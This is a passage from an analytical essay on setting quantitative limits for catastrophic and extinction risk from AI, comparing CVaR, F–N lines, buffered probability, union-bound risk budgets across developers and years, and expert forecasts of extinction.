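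van Beesten suggests working backwards from judgments about particular losses. A regulator would say how cautiously to treat losses with tails of different shapes, and then fit φ to the answers. The same paper gives a way to convert any spectral measure into an equivalent CVaR, and the result depends on the kind of loss. By its formulas, the exponential with a at 100 matches a tail fraction of about 1.5% for losses with an exponential tail and 2% for losses spread evenly over a range. Extinction has neither shape, because all its probability sits at a single death toll. For an extinction with a 2% chance, the matching tail fraction is about 2.3%, and for one with a 50% chance it is just over 50%.

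## Separate probability caps for each level of severity

A regulator can treat extinction more strictly than lesser disasters without using CVaR, by setting several probability caps, with a lower cap for each worse level of harm. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills a million or more people may not exceed 1%, and the chance of extinction may not exceed one in a million. The plan with a 0.9% chance of extinction, which passed the single 1% cap, now exceeds the extinction cap by a factor of 9,000, while a 0.9% chance of a million deaths is still allowed.

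This rule needs a ranking of the severity levels and a probability cap for each, but no numerical scale of severity. Disempowerment, for example, can have its own cap. People who disagree about how bad it is will probably want different caps, but they can negotiate one without first agreeing on a number for the loss. The rule also doesn't saturate, because the excess over the cap keeps growing with the probability. A 5% chance of extinction is 50,000 times the permitted probability, and a 50% chance is 500,000 times.

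The weakness is in the gaps between levels. A plan with a 0.9% chance of killing 7.9 billion people meets both caps because 100 million people would survive, even though its CVaR at a 1% tail fraction is 7.1 billion deaths. A third cap, on disasters that kill 100 million or more, could rule out this plan. A regulator who kept adding levels would end up with a continuous line giving the maximum probability allowed for every death toll.

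### F–N lines

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites already use such lines. The British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer proposed one for reactors in 1967, under which a large release of radioactive iodine had to be much rarer than a small one. Later versions count deaths. Write F(N) for the average number of accidents a year that kill N or more people. An F–N line (F for frequency, N for number) requires that

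$$F(N) \le \frac{K}{N^{b}} \quad \text{for every } N.$$

An F–N line limits the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths to K/N^b. K is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and b determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the toll rises. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the limit is a straight line with slope −b. For rare accidents, the yearly frequency is practically the same as the probability of an accident in a given year, so an F–N line amounts to a VaR limit at every tail fraction.

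The British line is based on one point from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy statement by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The statement proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the refineries and storage sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's since-withdrawn advice to inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed a slope of −1 through that point, which makes K 50/5,000, or 0.01.

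The Dutch line for industrial sites has K = 0.001 and a slope of −2, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook. The chapter calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and a slope of −2 risk averse, because under the steeper slope an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer. The usual reason for the steeper slope is that one explosion killing 1,000 people disturbs the public more than 1,000 separate road deaths do.

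| Deaths, N or more | UK line, 0.01/N (per year) | Dutch line, 0.001/N² (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6.4 × 10²² |

The last two rows are extrapolations that neither country's regulators intended. Even within their proper range, the lines are not strict caps. Dutch authorities have to justify accepting any site, whether or not it exceeds the line. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be used with common sense.

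### What the lines would mean for extinction

On the UK line, the permitted frequency of extinction is about 10⁻¹² a year. At that rate, the average wait would be about 58 times the age of the universe. Asteroids as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs strike roughly once in 100 million years, which is 8,000 times as often. The Dutch limit, about 10⁻²³ a year, is 80 billion times lower than the UK one.

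No test or accident record could show that an AI system met either figure. If an analyst calculated a risk of 10⁻²³, the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater than the risk itself. So in practice the extrapolated lines would ban any activity that anyone could plausibly connect with extinction. Some people may want such a ban, but proposing it openly would be clearer than deriving it from the safety record of Canvey Island. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and extinction involves 160 million times as many deaths as the accident the criterion describes.

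The level of the UK line (K) is harder to transfer to AI than its slope. With a slope of −1, a site whose accidents all kill the same number of people may cause at most 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that number is. This seems a reasonable allowance for one chemical plant, but it is little help in deciding what society should accept from a technology with much larger benefits and dangers. A regulator could keep the slope and choose another K. Setting K to 10,000 gives the same caps as the earlier CVaR limit of a million deaths at a 1% tail fraction, including a cap of 1.25 in a million on the probability of extinction.

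Choosing the slope revives some of the dispute about severity. With a slope of −1, the cap on extinction is 8,000 times as strict as the cap on a million deaths, which is the ratio of the death tolls. With a slope of −2, it is 64 million times as strict. Someone who counted 10¹⁶ future lives and wanted strictness to be proportional to severity would make it 10 billion times as strict. Separate caps needn't follow any such formula or reflect anyone's view of how much worse one outcome is than another. A regulator might set a cap partly by what it would cost developers to reduce that risk.

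A steep slope can also put a very high value on the harm from large accidents, which its supporters may not have noticed. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the risk consultant Høj, treats the slope as an exponent in the harm assigned to an accident. If an accident with one death counts as 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 values an accident with 1,000 deaths at 7 trillion francs, and a slope of −3 values it at 7,000 trillion, many times the world's annual output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly. For extinction, this would mean arguing openly about future generations instead of relying on an exponent to account for them.

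Still, some limit on the number of people who die together is essential. HSE also limits the yearly risk of death that an activity may impose on any one member of the public to 1 in 10,000, and treats 1 in a million as the upper guideline for "broadly acceptable" risk. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would meet that guideline for each person, but it would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year and is 800,000 times what the UK line permits.

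### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that F–N lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

The unreasonable conclusions arise because the verdict depends only on the worst point of a site's risk curve relative to the line. Høj gives an example with K = 0.01 and a slope of −1. A site that just meets the line, and whose accidents all kill the same number of people, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A site that touches the line at every death toll from 1 to 1,000 causes 0.075. The line treats the two as equally acceptable, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average. If tolls could run up to 8 billion, the factor would be about 23. This is a defect, but a small one compared with the factor of 80 billion by which the Dutch and British lines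 differ at extinction.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a worked example of the alleged inconsistency. One system has an accident every 10 years on average, and each accident kills 10 people. Another has an accident every 100 years on average, and each kills 100. With a limit line of 1/N, both systems are exactly at the limit. If a regulator judges them together and doubles the allowance to 2/N, the pair should also be exactly at the limit.

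| Deaths, N or more | Combined frequency per year | Permitted, 2/N | Share of the allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |

The pair uses at most 55% of its allowance. If both kinds of accident happened 50% more often, each system would fail the test if assessed alone, but the pair would still pass, using at most 82.5% of its allowance. An operator could therefore get two intolerable plants approved by submitting them as one.

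The inconsistency goes in only one direction, because two tolerable systems remain tolerable together if the regulator adds their allowances. At any death toll, the pair then uses no larger a share of its combined allowance than the worse of the two systems uses of its own.

CVaR fails the same test. In the earlier example of two hazards that never strike together, each had a CVaR of 600,000 deaths and the pair had a CVaR of a million. With a limit of 550,000 each, both hazards fail, but the pair passes a limit of 1.1 million. Subadditivity allows this because it only prevents the combined risk from exceeding the sum. For the consistency Evans and Verlander want, risks must add up exactly, as expected losses do. They recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents, with worse accidents weighted more heavily if one thinks they deserve it. Anyone who rejects F–N lines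 because of this inconsistency has the same reason to hesitate over CVaR.

Whether an activity is acceptable can also depend on the unit to which the limit applies. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a thesis on Dutch safety policy, compares two 25-kilometre routes for transporting hazardous materials. On the first, every kilometre just meets the Dutch limit for a single kilometre. On the second, one kilometre exceeds the limit fivefold and the rest are much safer. The rule accepts the first route and rejects the second, although the second has the lower F–N curve over the whole 25 kilometres.

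Defenders of F–N lines mostly accept the theoretical objections but argue that the lines are useful in practice. Jongejan concludes that they are difficult to reconcile with expected utility theory, but could still be useful for roughly balancing the risk of large accidents against other interests. HSE admits that the technique has drawbacks but says it has proved helpful "in the absence of much else". This defence is fair when a line is used to prompt a closer look. It is weaker when the line alone determines whether a project goes ahead, because developers would have a strong incentive to exploit the way the regulator draws the boundaries.

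Jongejan also discusses a more theoretical reply by Tim Bedford. If an accident with 10 deaths differs from one with 5 in more than the number of deaths, each size of accident can count as a separate concern with its own weight. For rare accidents, the expected disutility is then roughly the sum of each size's frequency times its weight. People can therefore coherently care especially about large accidents, but this reasoning supports a limit on the weighted sum rather than a separate limit for each size. The withdrawn HSE guidance similarly preferred expected deaths as a guide to further precautions, because research had questioned explicit extra weights for large accidents.

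### Buffered probability

A single cap can respond to severity beyond its threshold if it limits a different kind of probability. Rockafellar and Royset (2010), in *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures*, developed buffered probability for engineering. *Buffered probability of exceedance* extends the idea and defines it as the probability of a tail whose average equals the chosen threshold. For a loss threshold x, it is the tail fraction p at which

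$$\mathrm{CVaR}_p(L) = x.$$

The buffered probability is zero if no loss can exceed x, and 100% if the expected loss is x or more.

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction contributes 8,000 expected deaths, so CVaR is 8,000/p for any tail fraction p above one in a million. It equals a threshold of a million deaths when p is 0.8%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of two million deaths contributes 2,000 expected deaths, so CVaR equals the same threshold when p is 0.2%.

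| Risk | Probability of more than a million deaths | Buffered probability |
|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million chance of extinction | 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| One-in-a-thousand chance of 2 million deaths | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The risk of two million deaths looks 1,000 times as worrying as the risk of extinction when measured by ordinary probability, but extinction is four times as worrying when measured by buffered probability. A 0.5% cap on ordinary probability would allow both risks, while the same cap on buffered probability would rule out only the risk of extinction.

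The buffered cap is equivalent to a CVaR limit. CVaR never rises as the tail fraction grows, so when x is below the worst possible loss, the buffered probability is at most α exactly when CVaR at α is at most x. The buffered cap has the advantage of being expressed as a probability, but people may mistake the buffered probability for the chance that a million people die, which is 8,000 times smaller in the extinction example.

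Buffered probability also saturates, at a point that depends on the threshold. With a threshold of a million deaths, it reaches 100% once the chance of extinction is 1 in 8,000, so it is the same for a 5% chance of extinction as for a 50% chance. With a threshold of 4 billion deaths, it is 10% for the first risk and 100% for the second. A regulator could cap buffered probability at both thresholds to limit smaller disasters and still distinguish between large risks of extinction.

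However, buffered caps, unlike ordinary caps, need a severity scale. If extinction counts as 10¹⁶ lives, a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected loss of 10 billion lives, and its buffered probability at the million-death threshold rises from 0.8% to 100%.

### Thresholds for AI

Proposals for AI are much less precise than F–N lines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. Only a risk threshold limits both probability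 and severity, and one that set a maximum probability for each of several levels of severity would resemble a set of separate caps.

At the time, companies did not appear to have risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues pointed to industries that did, such as American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. But they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions on their own. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. A company would ask which capabilities could push the risk above the acceptable level, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

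Capability thresholds make sense as long as somebody works out how each capability relates to risk, because a threshold alone limits neither the probability nor the severity of harm. The same model could be fairly safe behind strong safeguards and very dangerous if criminals stole it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. In one arrangement they suggest, developers would model the paths from a hazard to harm, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with tolerances for probability and severity set in advance. Touzet and colleagues leave the figures to policymakers.

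Companies have not set the figures either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, so they put no definite limit on severity or probability.

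*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews unresolved problems at each stage of managing AI risk, including how to set criteria and how to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It sorts the problems by whether experts disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies have failed to do what experts already agree on. The paper uses a safety standard's definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, but it deliberately proposes no solutions and so sets no limit on either.

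The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to official levels. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. The tiers must be based on what the model can do, and may also include estimates of risk. A tier based on capabilities alone limits neither probability nor severity. If a company added the estimated chance of a stated death toll and refused to proceed above a certain probability, the tier would limit both, and would be one point on an F–N line. The code leaves it to the company to decide whether to do this and what probability to set.

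## Adding up risk across developers and over time

The limits considered so far apply to one plan at a time, but the public is exposed to every developer's plans together, year after year. AI companies accept this in principle. Anterola and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, and Google DeepMind's that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. The total risk may be too high even if every developer meets its own limit, and VaR can hide this because it isn't subadditive.

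### Two developers with a 4% risk each

Suppose two developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1. With α at 5%, each developer has a VaR of zero. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is above 5%, so their combined VaR is 1.

CVaR is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 for each developer. Both fail in 0.16% of cases, for a loss of 2, and cases with exactly one failure fill the other 4.84 percentage points of the tail. The combined CVaR is therefore

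$$\frac{0.0016\times 2 + 0.0484\times 1}{0.05} = 1.032,$$

which is below the sum of 1.6, as subadditivity requires.

VaR fails in this example only if the tail fraction α is at least 4% and less than 7.84%. A probability cap tends to produce this failure even though the range looks narrow, because every developer who complies has a risk of at most α, and with enough of them the combined risk will exceed α. With ten independent developers at 4% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 34%.

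### Thirty years at 1% a year

Risk also adds up over time. If the risk is 1% a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of a catastrophe within 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A regulator enforcing a 1% annual cap would still approve the activity every year. Under any constant annual cap above zero, the cumulative risk would eventually approach 100% if developers used the whole allowance every year.

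A risk estimate is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to assume that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective mitigations. The experts still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, a level that would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year, or 47% over 30 years.

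### Passing a limit by dividing the risk

A company with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe would fail a 5% cap. If it could split the work among five subsidiaries with independent risks of about 4.4% each, every subsidiary would pass, although the total risk would still be about 20%. A company could also stay under the cap by submitting ten models separately, each with a 1% risk, or by reporting monthly, because a risk of 1% a month would pass even though it adds up to about 11% a year.

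Splitting harm into separate incidents can have a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues point out that their estimates of harm from cyberattacks are yearly totals, while the $1 billion floor in California's SB 53 applies to a single incident. Twenty unrelated attacks that each did $900 million of damage would cost $18 billion, but none would reach the floor.

Replacing the cap with a CVaR limit for each firm wouldn't prevent this. If the catastrophe is extinction and α is 5%, the undivided company's CVaR is S, while each subsidiary's is only 0.88S. With a limit of 0.9S per firm, the company would fail and all five subsidiaries would pass. Subadditivity helps only if the regulator sets a total limit and divides it among the firms. If the subsidiaries' CVaR limits add up to 0.9S, their combined CVaR can't exceed 0.9S. Dividing a VaR limit in the same way doesn't guarantee this, because each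 subsidiary's VaR is zero.

### The union bound

A regulator can close the gap without CVaR, though, by dividing the probability. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or} \ldots \text{or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \cdots + P(A_n).$$

This rule, called the union bound, holds whether or not the events are independent. A regulator who wanted to keep the total risk from two developers under 5% could limit each to 2.5%. The two developers with a 4% risk would then both exceed their limit. If each had a 2.5% risk instead and the events were independent, the total would be 4.94%, so the bound would overstate it only slightly. To limit the total to 1% over 30 years, the regulator could allow one thirtieth of 1% a year. Without a final date, the yearly limits would have to shrink, for example by half each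 year.

The union bound also shows what VaR needs in order to add up. For any losses L₁ and L₂,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}(L_1+L_2) \le \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_1}(L_1) + \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha_2}(L_2),$$

because the total can exceed the right-hand side only if at least one loss exceeds its own VaR. The tail fractions have to add up as well as the losses. The example of the two developers uses 5% for each of them and 5% again for the total, which is why it breaks down.

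When losses can accumulate, the regulator must divide a VaR limit's loss threshold as well as its probability cap. Two plans that are each certain to kill 600,000 people both meet any cap on disasters with a million deaths, but together they kill 1.2 million. A CVaR limit or a limit on expected deaths is easier to divide because the regulator splits only one number. For extinction, there is no loss threshold to divide, and the union bound is enough. The union bound doesn't account for severity, so the regulator would still want stricter caps for worse disasters.

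The bound becomes useless when the separate probabilities add up to 100% or more. In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with mitigations. Five of the risks were above 10%, so the probabilities add up to more than 145%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 77%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would equal the largest of the 24 probabilities.

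Some proposals treat risk as a budget. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer who divides an overall risk budget among different capabilities, with a larger share for cyberattacks if the developer concentrates on coding. In its fictional example, a security measure keeps the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If ten developers each ran a 1% risk, independently of one another, the chance that at least one caused that much damage would be nearly 10% a year. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI risk continually, divides the budget for a single AI system among its datasets, hardware and models. Neither kind of budget limits the total risk across developers unless someone also sets a total and divides it among them.

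### Extinction can happen only once

Adding losses makes sense for disasters that can both happen. Extinction can happen only once, so if two developers might each cause it, their combined loss is the larger of their losses, not the sum. Adding the losses gives a combined CVaR of 1.032, which is impossible because it would mean killing 103% of humanity. The correct figure is 1, because every outcome in the tail is extinction.

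Taking the maximum doesn't fix the problem with VaR, which is still zero for each developer and 1 for the pair. But it does change whether independent or joint failures are better. Throughout the next table, each developer has a 4% risk and α is 5%.

| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | VaR of the sum | CVaR of the sum | CVaR if the catastrophe is extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
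| Never together | 8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 7.84% | 1 | 1.032 | 1 |
| Always together | 4% | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

For recoverable disasters, a shared flaw is the worst case in the table by CVaR, because both disasters happen at once, but the safest by VaR. For extinction, a shared flaw is in fact the safest case, because it halves the number of ways humanity could die out. These comparisons assume that sharing a flaw leaves each developer's own risk at 4%, which may not be true. Copying the same design might make all the developers safer if it is well tested, or more dangerous if it is bad.

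Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve System, prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when AI agents share an underlying model, adding more agents cannot reduce expected shortfall below a certain level. Suppose a million agents each do a millionth of the work and each has a 4% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the expected shortfall (the average share of the work lost in the worst 5% of cases) is just over 4%. If one flaw makes all the agents fail together, it is 80%, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting dependence on any single model.

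Making sure that AI models don't share the same flaws is good advice for disasters that each do limited damage, but it could raise the risk of extinction. If 100 models each had an independent 4% chance of killing everyone, the overall chance of extinction would be about 98%. If the risk instead came entirely from one flaw that all the models shared, the overall chance would be 4%.

### Dividing a total among developers

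Someone other than the developers probably has to set the limit on total risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two companies in which a catastrophe at either one ruins both. In the model, a company that fully accounts for its own ruin still deploys too early because it ignores its rival's. The model sets society's loss at twice one company's loss, which excludes harm to anyone outside the two companies.

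The simplest way to divide a total limit is to give each developer a fixed share of the permitted probability or CVaR. Each developer then needs to know only its own risk. But the shares may be stricter than necessary, because the combined CVaR is often well below the sum of the developers' separate CVaRs. With α at 5%, the two developers at 4% would together meet a total CVaR limit of 1.1, but each would exceed an equal share of 0.55.

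A more precise method is Euler allocation, named after the mathematician Leonhard Euler. Banks use it to divide the risk of a portfolio among its parts. Each part's contribution is the rate at which the total risk would rise if that part grew slightly. For CVaR with smoothly varying losses, this is the part's average loss in the cases where the total is worst:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L_i \mid L) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[L_i\,\mathbf{1}_{\{L \ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\}}\big].$$

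Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, shows that these contributions add up to the total, and that under subadditivity no part's contribution exceeds its risk on its own. Also, if a part earns more per unit of its contribution than the whole bank earns per unit of risk, expanding that part by a small amount improves the bank's overall ratio of earnings to risk. Tasche proves that, for smooth risk measures, only these contributions always have this last property.

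In the example, A and B are identical, so it is natural to give each half of 1.032, or 0.516. But this split is fragile because many cases tie at the edge of the tail. If A's catastrophe were slightly worse than B's, perhaps by only one death, every case in which only A failed would rank above every case in which only B failed. A's contribution would rise to about 0.8 and B's would fall to about 0.232. A regulator who listed catastrophes with round death tolls would therefore need a rule for ties.

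Extinction makes CVaR harder to divide between developers, because their separate losses don't add up to the combined loss and because CVaR stops rising once the probability of extinction reaches the tail fraction. Suppose A has a 20% chance of causing extinction, B has a 5% chance, and they never fail together. At a 5% tail fraction, the total CVaR is S, the loss from extinction, and a proportional division gives A 80% of it and B 20%. If A then cuts its risk to 5%, the total stays at S, but B's share rises to 50% even though B's risk hasn't changed. Dividing the probability of extinction instead of the CVaR avoids this.

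Euler allocation also needs far more information than fixed shares. The regulator must know how much each developer loses when total losses are worst, which depends on whether developers share data, methods or vulnerabilities. A developer can't work out its own contribution without knowing its rivals' risks. Tasche describes estimation for expected shortfall as fairly straightforward with a large sample of scenarios, but reports Yamai and Yoshiba's finding that the estimates are very volatile. He also mentions a criticism that the method doesn't suit large institutions whose parts manage their own risks, which seems stronger for rival companies than for departments of one bank.

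Contributions can be negative when parts of a portfolio offset each other, as *Capital allocation under the Fundamental Review of Trading Book* (2018) notes. A developer whose defensive system saved lives whenever a rival's system failed might have a negative contribution. A regulator would have to decide whether this entitled the developer to take more risk elsewhere.

Measuring each developer by what it adds to the risk that others have already created can understate the total. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI takes account of other companies in this way, through the concept of "marginal risk". Tasche shows that these additions sum to less than the total for smooth subadditive measures. In the example, removing either developer lowers CVaR from 1.032 to 0.8, so each adds only 0.232. If both would cause extinction through the same flaw and always at the same time, removing either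 one would leave the risk at 4%, so the marginal risk of each would be zero.

### Is subadditivity always desirable?

Some finance researchers think VaR's failure of subadditivity matters little in practice. In *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) study losses with heavy tails, where doubling a large loss divides the chance of exceeding it by about 2^k, and k is called the tail index. For two such independent losses, the VaR of the sum is about 2^(1/k) times the VaR of one of them. Subadditivity allows a factor of at most 2, so it holds when k = 3, where the factor is 1.26, but fails when k = 0.5, where the factor is 4. Daníelsson and colleagues prove that VaR is subadditive far enough into the tail whenever k is above 1, even for most kinds of dependent losses. They put k between 3 and 5 for most financial assets.

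The exceptions they describe include assets that hardly move for long periods and then jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate that the government suddenly devalues. In one example, an asset's returns normally have a standard deviation of 1, but there is a 0.9% chance of an extra loss of 10. Its VaR at 1% is 3.1, and splitting the money between two such assets with independent shocks raises this to 4.9. An AI catastrophe with a 0.9% probability and no harm otherwise is a more extreme case of the same pattern, so their defence of VaR doesn't cover it. They themselves warn that an institution that overlooks such violations may feel safer than it is.

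A different objection is that subadditivity can reduce capital requirements too much. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?* (Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues, 2006) considers regulators who require insurers to hold capital against losses. If two insurers merge and the rule lets them hold less capital in total, there may be less money available when both have large losses. In the paper's example, two losses are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and are equal whenever they are above 0.9. With CVaR at a 15% tail fraction, each insurer must hold 0.925, or 1.85 in total, but the merged company needs only 1.8. The merger raises the total expected loss beyond the required capital from about 0.006 to 0.01.

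They also show that VaR is the capital requirement that minimizes the sum of expected uncovered losses and the cost of holding capital. This is the same calculation as Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, with t as the amount of capital, and CVaR is the minimum sum divided by α. So VaR can be a sensible amount of capital to hold even when CVaR is the better measure of how bad losses could be. This argument for VaR has little force for extinction, because an AI developer's capital can't reverse the deaths.

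A merger can also change the losses themselves. *Bigger Is Not Always Safer* (Rau-Bredow, 2019) describes a bank with risky assets that merges with a bank that has borrowed heavily from other banks. A large loss on the risky assets could now bring down the merged bank and then its lenders, which would have been safe if the two banks had stayed separate. Similarly, if two AI companies merged and shared their systems, an intruder or a dangerous model could spread from one company's systems to the other's. Subadditivity doesn't limit these extra losses, so a regulator can't assume that the merged company's risk is at most the sum of the two companies' separate risks.

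Rau-Bredow also shows how diversification can make ruin more likely. Two independent projects each have a 99% chance of gaining 5% and a 1% chance of losing 25%. A bank with capital of 8% has a 1% chance of bankruptcy if it invests everything in one project. If it splits its money equally between them, a single failure costs it 10% overall, and the chance of bankruptcy rises to 1.99%. Rau-Bredow considers VaR the appropriate measure when all that matters is whether the bank fails. Extinction is similarly all-or-nothing. If it were the only catastrophe at issue, a cap on its total probability, divided among developers and time periods using the union bound, would fully serve the purpose of subadditivity.

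### When a regulator learns between periods

Dividing a budget by year assumes that nothing changes in the meantime, but a regulator will learn as developers test and deploy their systems. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) extends the theory of coherent measures to several dates. It allows for supervisors who check a position before the final date, and for a firm whose value is frozen once it becomes insolvent. Extinction can be treated the same way, by counting only the first time it happens.

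Their paper shows that CVaR can give inconsistent results at different dates. The next table restates one of their examples as losses, with α at 1%. After the first period, one of two equally likely pieces of news arrives.

| News after the first period | Possible final losses | CVaR after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 0 (97.4%), 7.5 (2%), 10 (0.6%) | 9 |
| Form 2 | 0 (99.1%), 10 (0.9%) | 9 |
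| No news yet | 0 (98.25%), 7.5 (1%), 10 (0.75%) | 9.375 |

Under a limit of 9, the plan fails today, although it will pass whatever the news turns out to be. Under Form 2, only 0.9% of cases do any harm, so the worst 1% includes some harmless cases. In the worst 1% of all cases today, losses of 7.5 from Form 1 replace those harmless cases, which makes the average higher.

Probability caps and limits on expected loss don't have this problem. If the chance of catastrophe will be at most 1% after any possible news, it is at most 1% today, because today's chance is an average of the later ones. Artzner and colleagues describe how to make coherent measures consistent over time by working backwards from the final date and measuring the risk one period at a time. This method is harder to explain than a single tail average, and the regulator would need probabilities for what it might learn as well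 as for the catastrophes.

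## Disputed probabilities and the pessimistic reading of conditional value-at-risk

Every calculation so far has taken the probabilities as given, but experts disagree greatly about the chance that AI will cause human extinction. CVaR seems to suit this problem because it also equals the expected loss under the most pessimistic probabilities within a certain range of the original ones. A regulator who distrusts an estimate might therefore hope that CVaR already allows for errors in it.

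### The largest expected loss over altered probabilities

Suppose outcome i has probability pᵢ and loss Lᵢ. A pessimist may replace these probabilities with others, qᵢ, but may not multiply any outcome's probability by more than 1/α. CVaR is the largest expected loss the pessimist can reach:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i L_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

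Mathematicians call this the dual formula. To see that no permitted q gives more than CVaR, take any level t. Then

$$\sum_i q_i L_i = t + \sum_i q_i (L_i - t) \le t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,(L_i - t)_+ ,$$

because dropping the negative terms can only raise the sum, and qᵢ is at most pᵢ/α. With the best choice of t, the right-hand side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.

The pessimist can also reach CVaR exactly. They raise the worst outcome's probability as far as the rule permits, then the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to one. By then they have used up α of the original probability, all from the worst cases, so the expected loss is the average over the worst α share.

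In the invented ten-year distribution, with α at 1%, the pessimist raises the chance of extinction from 0.3% to 30% and the chance of a million deaths from 0.5% to 50%. The remaining 20% goes to 10,000 deaths, and a harmless decade gets zero probability. The expected loss is 2,400,502,000 deaths, as before.

If extinction is the only possible harm and α is 10%, a 0.5% chance of extinction counts as 5%, so CVaR is 400 million deaths, compared with an expected loss of 40 million. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* credits the dual formula to the 1999 paper by Artzner and colleagues and presents this worst-case reading as a reason to use CVaR for cautious decisions.

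However, the factor of 1/α does not depend on the quality of the evidence. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate the frequency of large ones. CVaR multiplies a small chance of extinction from an asteroid by the same factor as a small chance of extinction from AI, for which there is no such record.

### How far the estimates disagree

The largest early exercise was a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the medians for two questions, whether AI would cause extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and whether it would kill more than 10% of humanity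 within five years.

The institute asked a new panel a question similar to the second between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The insider.gr article *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives the panel's overall medians.

| Survey | Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% |
| 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
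| 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.4% | 5% |

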